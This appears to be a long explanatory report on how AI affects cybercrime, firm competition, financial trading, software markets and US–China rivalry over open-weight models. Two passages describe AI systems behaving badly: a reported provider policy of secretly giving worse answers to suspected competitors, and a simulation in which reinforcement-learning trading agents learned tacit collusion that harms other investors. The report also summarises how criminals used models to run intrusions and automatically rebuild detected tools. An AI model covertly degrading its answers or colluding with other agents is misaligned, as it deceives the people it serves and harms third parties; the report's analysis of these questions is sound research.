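These are Anthropic's most notable cases, so they show what is possible better than what is typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on how worrying its use of AI was. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of that rise, and the score doesn't measure whether attacks worked. The sample also includes only accounts with enough recorded detail to analyse.

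Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, which means skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. This fits ordinary programming, where agents have made it less important to know how to write code. However, only 54 of the 832 accounts used the model to spread through a victim's network, and most criminals were still using it mainly to prepare.

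Governments also report a rise. In November 2026, India's cybersecurity agency warned that AI-assisted attacks had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). That month, the UK's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

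### More crime or more capable crime?

Existing precautions will stop most attacks if AI mainly increases the number of familiar ones, but even careful organisations will be vulnerable if it enables attacks that nobody could carry out before.

The NCSC's evidence points to more crime. None of the weaknesses it saw attackers use was new, and the AI agents' tools gave them no capabilities that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents worked faster and more thoroughly than people and were cheap enough to run at scale. They were also easy to detect, although the agency warns that later ones may be harder to detect. It thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

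Anthropic's account sounds more alarming. The company says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals, and that people working alone have run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

These two accounts are fairly consistent. A person who once could do very little and now runs a campaign against dozens of companies has become much more capable, but each of those companies faces an attack that a team could have carried out before. AI has made unskilled criminals more capable, but the evidence that it has extended what the most skilled can do is weaker, and the best of it concerns speed. One of the intrusions that Anthropic describes went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and another went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Attacks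 this fast could be over before a company's security staff return in the morning.

The record so far mostly predates the strongest models that criminals can now download. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The rise reported by the NCSC began in September, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro around November. AISI found that model comparable to Mythos 5. In June, Epoch AI judged that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch their software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Such abilities are now becoming available, and it is too early to know whether Epoch AI was right.

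### Hosted models, stolen access and downloads

Almost all the detailed cases come from hosted models, because only their providers can see what users do. Comparing the number of known cases would therefore make hosted models look more dangerous than open-weight ones, even if they were not.

Hosted access is also less controlled than it appears. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks against other organisations. The NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks to freely available attack software, combined with either "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. It doesn't say how much each of the two contributes. Criminals do pay these resellers, which suggests that they still find hosted models worth having.

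A provider's ban still has some value. Suppose the ransom gang has to switch to a weaker open-weight model and its success rate falls from 2% to 1%. At $20 per attempt, the smallest worthwhile target rises from $1,000 to $2,000. The household is no longer profitable to attack, but the dental practice still is. A ban protects less as the gap between open and closed models shrinks.

### Do state-backed groups gain more than ordinary criminals?

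Governments were already attacking the targets they cared about most. A spy agency that wants the plans for a military drone doesn't need to make a profit, so it had reason to attack before AI made attempts cheaper, just as the gang did with the manufacturer. AI mostly lets the agency run more attacks at once.

Anthropic's main example is a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole a drone maker's complete software kit for a vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The group used AI to rebuild its tools automatically whenever security products recognised them. Attackers normally have to replace a detected tool by hand, so the automation left defenders with much less time than they usually gain from detecting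 one.

Ordinary criminals have probably gained more technical skill than state hackers, because they started with less. According to CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's findings, state hackers have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups now use Artex, the attack software that the NCSC sees most often.

State-backed groups keep their other advantages. Their members are paid whether or not an attack succeeds, so they can spend years on one target, and their own police are unlikely to arrest them. They also have colleagues who know what to do with a stolen drone design, while a criminal would first have to find a buyer. Guru and colleagues gave their maximum score to a suspected state-sponsored campaign from 2025 that broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The campaign stood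 out for how well its operators had organised the AI to carry an attack through many stages on its own. Its range of techniques was no wider than that of dozens of medium-scoring accounts.

No public data allow a proper comparison between the two groups. Anthropic sees only the state hackers who use Claude, and the most careful state hackers may well run models on their own governments' computers instead.

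### What defenders have on their side

Defenders control the systems that criminals are trying to enter, so they can read all their own code, search it for flaws before releasing it and watch everything that happens on their network. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the affected version reached the public. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks says leading models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Murphy and Stone think AI could have found the old application that Equifax forgot, and they expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders.

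Defenders can also share the cost of fixing a flaw. If finding, checking and repairing it costs $10,000 and a million computers install the repair, the cost is one cent per computer. Criminals share tools too, but a repair permanently stops all of them from using that flaw on any computer that has installed it.

Police can protect people in ways that no AI model can. Since 2024, the FBI has contacted more than 8,000 people while they were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and it estimates that this reduced losses by more than $500 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $60,000 per person, and the total is equivalent to more than half of all the AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025.

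However, defenders need more reliable AI than criminals do. A ransom gang can do well with a model that fails 49 times out of 50, but a hospital couldn't use an agent that disconnected the wrong machine even one time in 50. Zhang argues that unreliable AI tools are hardest to trust in the systems that attackers most want to reach, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would gain more in the short term. The NCSC's David Chismon also expects attackers to benefit more at first, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

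Criminals therefore seem likely to benefit in the short term, mainly by attacking organisations that are slow to update their software and people who are vulnerable to fraud. Companies such as Google and Mozilla may be gaining on criminals at the same time, because they can search their own code for flaws, fix them and install the fixes within days. A dental practice can't do this itself, so it depends on software that updates automatically and a bank that questions unusual payments before they go through.

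## Do banks and other large firms keep their lead?

Banks can all buy the same AI models, and so can criminals. If everyone has a model, it can't put one firm ahead of another. But large firms also have private data, licences and millions of customers, which are much harder to buy, and AI can make these more profitable.

### When everyone can buy the same input

Suppose a town has twenty firms that prepare tax returns but only one licensed to audit companies, and AI then cuts the cost of both jobs by three-quarters.

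| | Tax return (twenty firms) | Audit (one licensed firm) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before AI | $200 | $2,000 |
| Price before AI | $220 | $3,000 |
| Profit before AI | $20 | $1,000 |
| Cost once everyone has AI | $50 | $500 |
| Price once everyone has AI | $70 | $3,000 |
| Profit once everyone has AI | $20 | $2,500 |

The first tax firm to use AI makes $170 per return, because the price is still $220. Then its competitors buy the same model and undercut it until the price falls to about $70, so customers get the saving. The auditor might lower its price a little to attract more work, but nobody can take its clients, so it keeps most of the saving.

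When an input becomes cheap for everyone, profit moves to whatever remains scarce. A bank's scarce assets include its licence to take deposits, the capital that regulators require, years of payment records and its customers' trust. A few large banks also got Claude Mythos before the public could use anything similar, but that advantage lasts only until others have comparable models.

AI can weaken some of a large firm's other advantages. A consulting firm that won contracts because it had 200 people who could write good reports loses that advantage if a firm of five can now write as many good ones. If an AI agent will do the paperwork, banks might lose customers who stay only because moving an account is tedious. Large firms will therefore probably keep a lead that rests on something AI can't supply, but not one that rests on having a lot of skilled staff.

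### Trading on news that everyone can read

Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. Whoever understands the news first can buy at about $100, but that buying pushes the price up. Once thousands of traders have used models to analyse the same news, the price is $102 and nobody can profit from the news.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested how much a general-purpose model could earn this way. They gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't simply remember what had happened. (Such leaks are one of the pitfalls that Zhang and Zhang (2026) discuss in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*.)

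Portfolios based on GPT-4's ratings moved in the predicted direction on about 90% of days. Nobody could have traded on most of these moves, because prices had already reacted. But prices kept drifting the same way for another day or two, especially for small companies and after bad news. Buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

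The profits shrank over time. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured them with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies.

| Period | Sharpe ratio of the GPT-4 strategy |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

The signal seems to be disappearing as more traders learn to use it, and Lopez-Lira and Tang call the decline suggestive evidence of this. The explanation fits the later declines better than the fall from 6.54 to 3.68, which ChatGPT's popularity can't explain because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. The 6.54 figure also covers just three months. Lopez-Lira told i3-invest, in *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, that the basic strategy had probably already stopped working.

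The strategy earned more with better models. Over the whole period, its Sharpe ratio was 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with GPT-3.5, and it lost money with most of the simplest models. Markets reacted efficiently to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but slowly to news that takes more interpretation, such as insiders trading their own company's shares. A trader can therefore still profit from being the first to have a model that picks up information other traders' models miss.

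### A large fund and a private investor with the same model

If the GPT-4 strategy replaces all its holdings every day, it makes four trades a day, buying one group of shares, selling another short, and then reversing both. It returns 0.34% a day before trading costs, so it breaks even when each trade costs 0.085%. If a large fund pays 0.02% per trade and a private investor pays 0.1%, the fund gains 0.26% a day and the investor loses 0.06%.

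| | Large fund | Private investor |
|---|---|---|
| Amount on each side of the strategy | $100 million | $10,000 |
| Daily return before costs | 0.34% | 0.34% |
| Daily trading costs | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| Average daily result | $260,000 gain | $6 loss |

The investor loses money on the same advice from the model that earns the fund a profit. Lopez-Lira and Tang likewise conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited in practice.

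The fund can also afford to read more. At Claude Fable 5's launch price, processing a 100,000-token annual report costs about a dollar, so processing one from each of the 4,123 companies costs about $4,100. That is 41% of the investor's $10,000, but only 0.0004% of a $1 billion fund. Research costs the same no matter how much money you then invest, which gives large funds an advantage however cheap tokens become. They can also buy faster connections to the exchange and private data, such as records of card purchases that reveal a shop's sales before the company reports them.

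Large firms have one disadvantage. The drift was strongest in small companies, and anyone investing $100 million in them will push up the price before they finish buying. A small professional firm might therefore earn a higher percentage return than a giant one.

Private investors don't have to compete with faster traders. Someone who buys a fund that tracks the whole market and holds it for thirty years loses almost nothing to them, and if AI makes prices more accurate, that person gets a fair price without following the news. The people most likely to lose are those who act on a chatbot's trading tips after others have already traded on the same information.

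### AI traders that learn not to compete

The argument that an input stops being profitable once it is common assumes that firms compete. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that trading algorithms can learn to trade less aggressively instead.

Dou and colleagues simulated a market in which two AI traders knew an asset's true value. The other participants were traders who bought and sold at random, investors who ignored information about the asset's value, and a market maker who set the price. The AI traders used a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates how profitable each possible order is and updates those estimates by trial and error. They could not communicate, and each tried only to maximise its own profit. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither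 AI trader had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

When one of two informed traders places a large order, it earns more that round but pushes the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for both. When there was little random trading, the two AI traders learned to place small orders. If the price moved further than expected, which could mean that one of them had placed a large order, both traded aggressively for a round or two and then went back to small orders. The risk of this punishment kept their orders small. They earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, which was about three-quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. When the researchers hid the previous price, neither trader could detect a large order by the other, and the extra profit fell to zero.

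When there was a lot of random trading, the AI traders also earned extra profit, but for a less sophisticated reason. A large order sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck, and the algorithm then stopped placing large orders, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. Both traders made the same mistake, so both earned more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

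In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement and that, according to the paper, there was none. The distinction matters a great deal in court, because laws against cartels usually require an agreement, but the investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount either way.

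Open access could make this problem better or worse. In the theory behind the first kind of collusion, extra profits shrink as the number of informed traders grows, and open access should increase that number. But Dou and colleagues also found that collusion is easier when traders use the same algorithm, which is more likely if everyone builds on the same few models. They think traders would avoid better algorithms, because rivals would copy them and everyone's extra profit would disappear. That seems doubtful for real markets, where trading firms have spent heavily for decades to be slightly faster than each other. The experiment shows that such collusion is possible, but it used two traders and a very simple algorithm, so it can't show how common collusion is.

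### What a bank can see

In fraud prevention, a bank's main advantage is information that neither the criminal nor the victim has. AI helps a criminal write a convincing message, but the bank can examine the payment instead of the message. It can check whether the customer has paid this account before, whether the amount and the device are unusual, and what happened to other customers who sent money to the same account. The customer has only their own account history and a plausible story to go on, while the criminal knows only which of their own attempts worked.

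A large bank and a small one can run the same AI model, but the large one has much more data to give it. Suppose a criminal persuades 40 people around the country to send money to one account. A bank with a quarter of the country's customers would have about ten of the victims on average, so it could become suspicious after the second or third payment and stop the rest. A bank with 1% of customers would have a 67% chance of having none of the victims and would rarely have more than one, so it would have no pattern to notice. Small banks can partly make up for this by sharing records with each other or buying fraud scores from a card network.

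Even a good fraud detection system raises mostly false alarms, because fraud is rare. A bank might handle a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. If its system catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments, it flags 80 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 honest ones. Staff then have to contact more than 60 customers for each fraud they stop. Banks can benefit from better data, which can reduce the false alarms, and from AI, which could make the phone calls cheaper.

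Criminals can learn about a bank's fraud-detection system by sending small test payments and seeing which ones it blocks, and AI agents make such tests easy to run. But the bank is well placed to notice the tests because they pass through its own computers. Fraud is hardest to detect when the customer makes the payment willingly from their usual phone, since most of the signals look normal. Banks have good reason to keep the details of their systems secret, but this secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to measure the banks' advantage.

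A bank that can beat criminals may not protect its customers as well as it could. If the customer bears the loss, the bank has less reason to pay for thousands of phone calls a day.

### Do large firms use AI more?

Large firms are well ahead in adopting AI. ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, published by an association for small business, gives these figures for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries:

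| Firms | Share using AI, 2023 | Share using AI, 2025 | Increase in percentage points | 2025 share as a multiple of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 17.5% | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Medium-sized | 13.6% | 29.5% | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% | 21.7 | 1.7 |

The gap in AI use between large and small firms grew from 23 percentage points to 35. In relative terms the gap narrowed, since large firms were more than four times as likely as small firms to use AI at the start of the period and three times as likely at the end. In Britain, the share of large firms using AI rose from under 20% to 44% over the same period, while the share of small firms rose far less, according to Cambridge's Bennett School (2026).

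The gap is similar in more recent American data. In spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between December and May, AI use rose among firms with 20 or more employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

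These surveys exaggerate the difference, because a large firm has more people who might be using AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, points out that a large firm can more easily answer "yes" even if AI has little effect on its business. If every worker in the country had a 1% chance of using AI, a firm of four would have a 4% chance of containing at least one user, and a firm of 250 would have a 92% chance. Allen concludes that adoption rates alone can't show whether AI favours the largest firms or helps small ones compete.

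Most firms that have adopted AI don't use it for much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American adopters in the Census survey's 2026 supplement used it in three or fewer business functions. Only 7% of firms in a euro-area study called their use significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). In the same study, larger firms were ahead, but so were younger ones, particularly those founded around or after late 2022. A firm that starts with AI doesn't have to retrain anybody or replace old systems.

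### More new firms, but the same number of customers

If AI makes it cheaper to start a business, established firms could face more competition even as they use AI more. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that startup formation was 20% higher in industries where generative AI can do more of the work. The new firms were smaller, and many were in regions with little venture capital. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, compared areas of China that had many people with AI skills when ChatGPT came out with areas that had few. New firms surged in the skilled areas, an increase equal to 6% of all new firms in the country. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and fewer large ones started.

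Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that American startups with a lot of work that AI could do cut junior staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, but then grew faster and raised money sooner. So AI seems to help people start firms and run them with fewer employees. That doesn't mean those firms take customers from established ones. Part of the increase that Bena and colleagues found also comes from startups selling AI products, which may not compete with the older firms in their industry.

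The best evidence on whether extra output reaches customers comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

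| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Commits may have risen partly because developers adopted AI when they were busy. To test this, Demirer and colleagues checked what happened when developers adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of AI agents that work alongside the developer, so busyness probably explains only a small part of the increase.

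Releases probably rose less because people still have to review, test and publish the code. If a release takes ten weeks and three of those are spent writing code, an AI that wrote the code instantly would still leave seven weeks of work, so the developer could release at most 43% more. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. This could change, since newer agents already do some of the later steps.

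The extra releases don't seem to have won many users. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month in 2023 and 2024, and around 100,000 came out in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps also stayed roughly flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

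Some small developers may still have gained. If monthly app releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. But with total ratings unchanged, the same attention would be split among more developers.

Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether people just haven't found them. If people haven't found them, established companies have a large advantage, because a firm with ten million users can show those users a new feature on the day it is finished. Access to users is worth more now that everyone can write software cheaply. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, so it would miss any gains large firms are making there.

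### The firms that sell the AI

AI developers can profit from a contest whoever wins. If two companies in a lawsuit start with equal budgets and each spends an extra $100,000 on AI, their odds under the contest formula don't change, but the developer gains $200,000.

A developer pays for training once and then earns the difference between the price of each token and the cost of producing it. If training costs $1 billion and the developer earns $5 per million tokens after running costs, it has to sell 200 trillion tokens to break even. It has to sell them before competitors offer something as good for less. This favours developers that already have millions of customers when a new model is ready.

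Customers gradually come to depend on one model. A company writes instructions that suit it, connects it to the company's databases and checks that the results are reliable. Suppose the company has 200 automated procedures, and an employee paid $80 an hour needs five hours to test each one with a new model. Switching then costs $80,000. If the new model would save $3,000 a month, the company needs more than two years to recover the cost, and by then both models will be obsolete. AI can do some of the testing, which should make switching cheaper, but a person still has to approve the results where mistakes are expensive.

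A developer that other firms depend on can set the price, decide which uses to allow, and compete with its own customers. For instance, companies that sell coding tools built on Claude compete with Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could make answers worse, without telling the user, when someone appeared to be using the model to train a competing AI. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to set it.

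A firm that refuses to help its competitors is behaving normally, and few people would expect a carmaker to lend its factory to a rival. Secretly giving them worse answers is more troubling, because a customer may act on a bad answer instead of going elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

### How open-weight models limit prices

Open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that many American firms use, give customers an alternative to closed models. The developer of a closed model can charge more than the price of an open one only to the extent that its model is worth more to the customer.

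Suppose a company uses AI to process invoices. An open model costs one cent per invoice and makes mistakes on 3% of them, while a closed model makes mistakes on 1%. If each mistake takes $2 of staff time to correct, the closed model saves four cents in corrections per invoice, so the company will pay at most five cents per invoice for it. If each mistake costs $500 because the money goes to the wrong supplier, the closed model prevents $10 of losses per invoice, and its developer can charge up to $10.01. Cheap open models therefore limit the price of closed models much less when mistakes are expensive.

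Models that get the same results can differ greatly in price. Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro on the short AISI security tasks that both models always solved. Many customers still pay more, perhaps because they also have harder tasks, don't want to test several models or don't trust the cheaper one with their data.

The limit is weakest for the newest abilities, because the leading developers compete only with each other until an open model catches up. A developer can keep charging a premium by continually releasing better models, but it has to pay for each new round of training. The limit would also weaken if companies like Moonshot stopped giving their models away.

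When a model's weights are open, more of what customers pay goes to the few companies that own most of the computers. Any hosting company can offer the same model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running the chips. But the chips remain scarce, so their owners can still make a profit.

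## Does open access narrow the gap between strong and weak states?

States have seldom gained power from a new technology just by having it, or even by having it first. In 1918 Britain commissioned HMS Argus, the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck. Other navies soon had carriers, but the American and Japanese navies were the ones that learned to use them as their main striking force. In Britain, the air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the years between the wars.

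### Two theories of who gains from a new technology

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who uses aircraft carriers as a case in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs to adopt and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. The cost is lower if civilian industry already makes something similar. Reorganising is hardest for old institutions that have a fixed idea of their main job and rarely experiment.

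| Innovation | Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | A lot | A lot | A few rich navies |
| Nuclear weapons | A lot | Less | A few states that could pay for them |
| Suicide bombing | Little | A lot | Mostly newer militant groups |

When money is the main obstacle to adopting an innovation, rich states adopt it first and pull further ahead. When the main obstacle is reorganisation, a strong state can lose ground to a poorer one that changes faster. If an innovation requires little money or reorganisation, almost everyone adopts it and nobody keeps an advantage for long.

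A free download removes most of the cost of obtaining an AI model. A ministry that only wants to translate foreign documents barely has to reorganise, so that use should spread quickly. An army that wants software to decide where to send 500 drones has to change who gives orders and who answers for mistakes. Under Horowitz's theory, weak states have a chance to catch up, but only if their armed forces can change faster than their rivals'.

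The political scientist Jeffrey Ding focuses on the economic strength that pays for armies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, add most to national power when they spread through the whole economy, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. He disputes the common view that a country gets ahead by dominating an exciting new industry. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of American machine tools through many industries, helped by wide training in mechanical engineering.

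If Ding is right, open-weight models spare a country the less important task, inventing the technology. The country still has to train people and persuade thousands of firms and offices to change how they work. AI agents might make this easier by doing some of the engineers' work. But someone who understands a tax office, for example, still has to tell the agent what that office needs.

### The United States and China have similar models but unequal computing power

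China is the main test of whether a country that lacks chips can catch up in AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The table compares GLM-5.2's results with the best result among three American models, Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

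| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest | 98.6% | 100% |
| PhD-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code | 21.4% | 57.2% |

Chinese models looked almost equal to American ones on tests where both scored near the maximum, but were far behind on long, difficult tasks. Newer Chinese models have done better, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking.

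The gap in computing power is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s.

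SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site. The 90% range for the Horinger estimate is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The size of a country's largest data centre is an imperfect guide to national strength, because a country could make up for smaller data centres by having more of them. Chip production is a better guide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. The ratio between the two countries is different, because Nvidia sells to much of the world and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips. But the gap won't close soon. China is learning to make more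 of the fast memory that AI chips need, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028.

Spending follows the same pattern. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

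The extra computing power is useful even when the models are equally good, because it lets the United States run more agents at once in its companies, laboratories and spy agencies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone served its users with more than ten times the compute that Horinger has now. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models while the United States kept its lead in total compute.

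### Why give a model away?

Open weights partly solve China's shortage of chips. Alibaba would have to find the chips to serve a billion foreigners from its own data centres, but a company in Brazil that downloads Alibaba's Qwen runs it on its own chips.

Chinese developers' practice of releasing open-weight models grew out of a shortage of advanced chips. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, traces the practice to late 2022, when the United States restricted exports of these chips to China and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Chinese developers rushed to produce their own models, and open-weight models soon became central to that effort.

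China also gains influence over what foreigners build. Programmers who learn to use Qwen write tools for it, and those tools attract more users. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised to promote Chinese open-source models and train thousands of AI practitioners in developing countries, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026).

Free models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which also leaves them less money to train their next models. The harm to the United States as a whole is smaller, since other American firms can use the free models cheaply. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

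The harshest account of China's motives comes from a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It also says that state funds and subsidised computing power keep loss-making developers in business. This gives reason to believe that some Chinese officials want foreigners to depend on Chinese technology, but it doesn't show that each company releases its weights for that purpose. Z.ai, for example, earned only $105 million in 2025, so it had an obvious commercial reason to make its models better known.

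The same report accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on those answers. If so, public access to hosted American models has helped China catch up. But a developer can copy answers only from a model that already exists and that it can access.

### What a user state risks

The committee chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it.

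The comparison with phone networks is only partly right. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, while a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. According to the chairs' own report, replacing a model can take months, which is bad but much better than years. Their stronger point is that the models are hard to find. A company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into a product, and the buyer may never learn where the model came from. Their recommendations include listing the AI components in products, like the ingredients on a packet of food.

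A user state's main risk is that the next model won't be free. Suppose it relies on Chinese models six months behind the world's best, and China stops releasing them. If another country offers open models a year behind, the user state loses six months. If its only alternative is a national model two and a half years behind, it loses two years. China's power over its users therefore depends heavily on whether anyone else gives away good models. The House report recommends an American open-weight programme, which would make user states safer by giving them a second supplier.

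Model licences matter less to governments than to firms. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An airline that operates in many countries has to take that requirement seriously, but a foreign court can do little about a defence ministry running its own copy of a model.

A state that uses an open model also takes on any biases the developer trained into it. Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square", according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. This gap wouldn't matter to a port authority sorting cargo records, but it would to an education ministry writing history lessons. Users can retrain an open model to remove a bias they know about, but finding unknown biases takes specialists, and weak states have the fewest of them.

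### China's draft export controls

China's government is unsure how much of its AI to share. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's July speech called for openness and then, in its next point, for security and control. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported the same month that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

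On October 16 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), published draft controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until November 15. Until the final rules take effect, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies. Under the draft, a large model would need an export licence if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best. The magazine writer 荣 (2026) worked out what this would mean for current models in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*.

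| Model | Condition it meets | Weights already public? | Would the controls restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over two trillion parameters | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over two trillion parameters | Yes, for the open version | Not the open version |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Among the world's ten best | Yes | No |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over two trillion parameters | No | Yes |

The exemption covers technology that is already public. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that the ministry promises nearly automatic licences for new open-source releases. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and other hosted services, but installing one on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export.

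These rules would not affect today's open models, and might not affect next year's. But once a company needs a licence, even an automatic one, to release a model, the government can easily stop a release. The ministry also promises easier terms for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so access to some Chinese technology could become a reward for joining.

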